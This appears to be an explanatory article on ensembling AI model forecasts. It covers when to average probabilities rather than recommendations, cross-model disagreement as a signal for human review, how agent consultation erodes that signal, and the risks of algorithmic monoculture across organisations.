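Averaging the probabilities before applying the threshold keeps information about each model's confidence, which a vote discards. If the hospital changes how it weighs the different errors, it can also adjust the threshold without running the models again.

Averaging recommended actions can be worse than following either recommendation. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, each curable only by a full dose of its own drug. One model puts the chance of the first disease at 90% and recommends the first drug, while the other puts it at 30% and recommends the second. Averaging the recommendations gives half a dose of each drug, which would cure neither disease. Averaging the probabilities gives a 60% chance of the first disease, so the patient should get a full dose of the first drug.

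Even when actions can be averaged, it is better to average the forecasts first and allow for costs only once, at the end. Suppose a shop manager's averaged forecast is 100 units, with a typical error of 10 that follows a bell curve. If running out costs four times as much per unit as having stock left over, she should order about 108 units, enough to meet demand 80% of the time. If she averaged the models' recommended orders instead, some might already include a safety margin, and she could add a second one by mistake.

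An average doesn't show why the forecasts differ. The third model may have given 40% because it alone accounted for the patient's kidney disease, or because it misread the drug's name. A pharmacist can check both explanations, which is the main argument for referring cases to a person when models disagree widely.

### Disagreement as a warning

A model's own confidence won't reveal the errors it makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring the probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer, with a low probability indicating high disagreement. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a system can apply it to every case and send those with high disagreement to a person or a stronger model.

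Models may disagree because a text is ambiguous, rather than because one of them has made a mistake. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models classified texts that people had also classified, and the models disagreed with one another much more on texts that people disagreed about. In the studies with more reliable human answers, the models' average agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A reviewer of an ambiguous text may find that the instructions are unclear and that no answer is plainly right.

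Agreement can mislead too, because models that share an error can be unanimously wrong, and people readily follow a unanimous panel.

### What consultation does to agreement

Agreement becomes less informative when models see one another's views before voting. Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, using 1,272 US medical exam questions and 2,000 Vietnamese ones. Three agents analysed each question separately and voted, then each read a short report summarising all three analyses and voted again.

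AUROC measures how well agreement identifies wrong answers. It is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect. The table shows results on the Vietnamese questions for three copies of Qwen3-32B and for a team of three different models.

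| Measure | Copies, before | Copies, after | Different models, before | Different models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 72.3% | 94.9% | 39.6% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy when unanimous | 79.8% | 72.7% | 86.3% | 73.5% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 14.6% | 25.9% | 5.4% | 20.9% |
| AUROC of agreement | 65.4 | 53.6 | 68.1 | 57.4 |

Before consultation, different models agreed unanimously less often than copies of the same model did, but their agreement was more reliable. Consultation removed nearly all of that advantage. In the main experiments, which used copies of one of three models on both sets of questions, consultation lowered the AUROC from 62–69 to 54–57. It hardly changed accuracy, which stayed within 1.2 points of that of a majority vote on the first round.

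Agreement lost its value because agents switched to the majority's answer almost regardless of who was right. When two agents agreed and one dissented, the dissenter switched in 59% to 72% of cases where it had been right and 63% to 78% of cases where it had been wrong. In a simulation where only wrong dissenters switched, the AUROC stayed between 61 and 68.

Nguyen Van and colleagues recommend recording the votes cast before any interaction and using them to decide which cases need a clinician. With Qwen on the US questions, the error rate was 10.2% among the cases that remained after referring the fifth with the least initial agreement. When agreement after consultation was used to choose the referrals, the error rate was 15.5%, little better than the 16.7% with no referral. Stopping when the first votes were unanimous cut model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7 per question, with almost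 no change in accuracy.

The first votes are still a weak safeguard when errors are serious. If a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as having to do a review that would catch it, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. Even before consultation, the copies' unanimous answers were wrong 6% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. On those figures, a clinician should review every answer. The study used fairly small open models and exam questions, so stronger models might make fewer unanimous mistakes.

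Discussion can be more useful when agents have different evidence to share. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave all the forecasting agents the same half of the available documents and divided the rest among them. The agents then exchanged arguments and supporting documents, but not probabilities. The system's Brier scores were 13% and 18% better than those of the strongest alternative on two sets of questions. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when all the agents started with the same documents. Some of the overall improvement may come from a correction that pulled forecasts towards 30%, which the researchers had tuned on the first set of questions.

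More contact between agents can help. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge news claims while seeing the verdicts of two to six others. In their best setting for GPT-4o, going from two connections to six raised accuracy from 79% to 85% and sped up agreement. They warn that more connections also increase the risk that agents confidently converge on a wrong verdict, but this applies mainly when the early majority is wrong.

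### Unanimous signals to buy

Models can also be unanimous without communicating. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily "buy" and "sell" calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would be expected to reach 64.9%. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones.

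When the models agree almost every time, a trader can't use their agreement to decide which calls to trust. After a market fall, 31% of the stocks they unanimously rated "buy" didn't rise over the next month or so. Still, unanimous "buys" were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the stocks rose in general.

The study probably overstates how often the models agree. It doesn't count "hold" as a call, so it leaves out days when one model's answer was "sell" and another's was "hold". Overall, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", but "sell" was very rare on the occasions when all three models made a call. There were only 189 such occasions, all from one market in 2026.

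### When many organisations follow the same model

Shared errors matter more when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, one fails per year whether or not they use the same model. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all depend on one model and always fail together, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail. A simultaneous failure is worse than 100 separate ones if the hospitals rely on one another for help.

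Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing a model can lower the average quality of decisions even without a sudden shock. They consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, which has the same errors, whereas a separate evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently.

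A numerical example illustrates their result. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms' own evaluators and by 0.465 for the algorithm. The evaluators then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 59%. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire.

| Firm's own choice | If the other firm uses its own evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
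|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.233, which is less than the 1.241 they would each get if neither did. The loss here is under 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

Later work suggests such losses are usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared advice doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm affects who is left without a job but doesn't change the number of people without one. They also argue that firms have a reason to seek new information when their competitors all use the same algorithm.

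Using different models may not prevent shared failures. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants independently at random, though some of those rejected may have been poor fits for the job. Firms that used each AI developer's latest model made the best hires, even though those models' choices were more alike than randomly chosen models' choices.

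Averaging is one possible remedy. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of their value. The firms hired best when they all used the average of their estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when they all shared a single estimate. The shared average worked best because every decision drew on all the information. However, the firms' errors in the simulation were independent, unlike those of AI models.

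Organisations that average similar models may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two hospitals each average three models, with no model in common. All six models have a typical error of 10, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging reduces the typical error to 8.2, but the correlation between the two averages' errors is 0.75, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that all six models share. Each hospital therefore makes fewer large errors, but those that remain are more likely to occur at both. If the hospitals average the same three models in the same way, they make the same errors.

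Gaps in shared training data are one source of such errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers a rare group of people who may be missing from the data. If one patient in 1,000 belongs to such a group, a random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing the group entirely. If it did miss them, three models trained on that set would all lack evidence about the group, and averaging the models couldn't supply it. If each model had its own random set of 1,000 records, the chance that all three sets missed the group would be about 5%.
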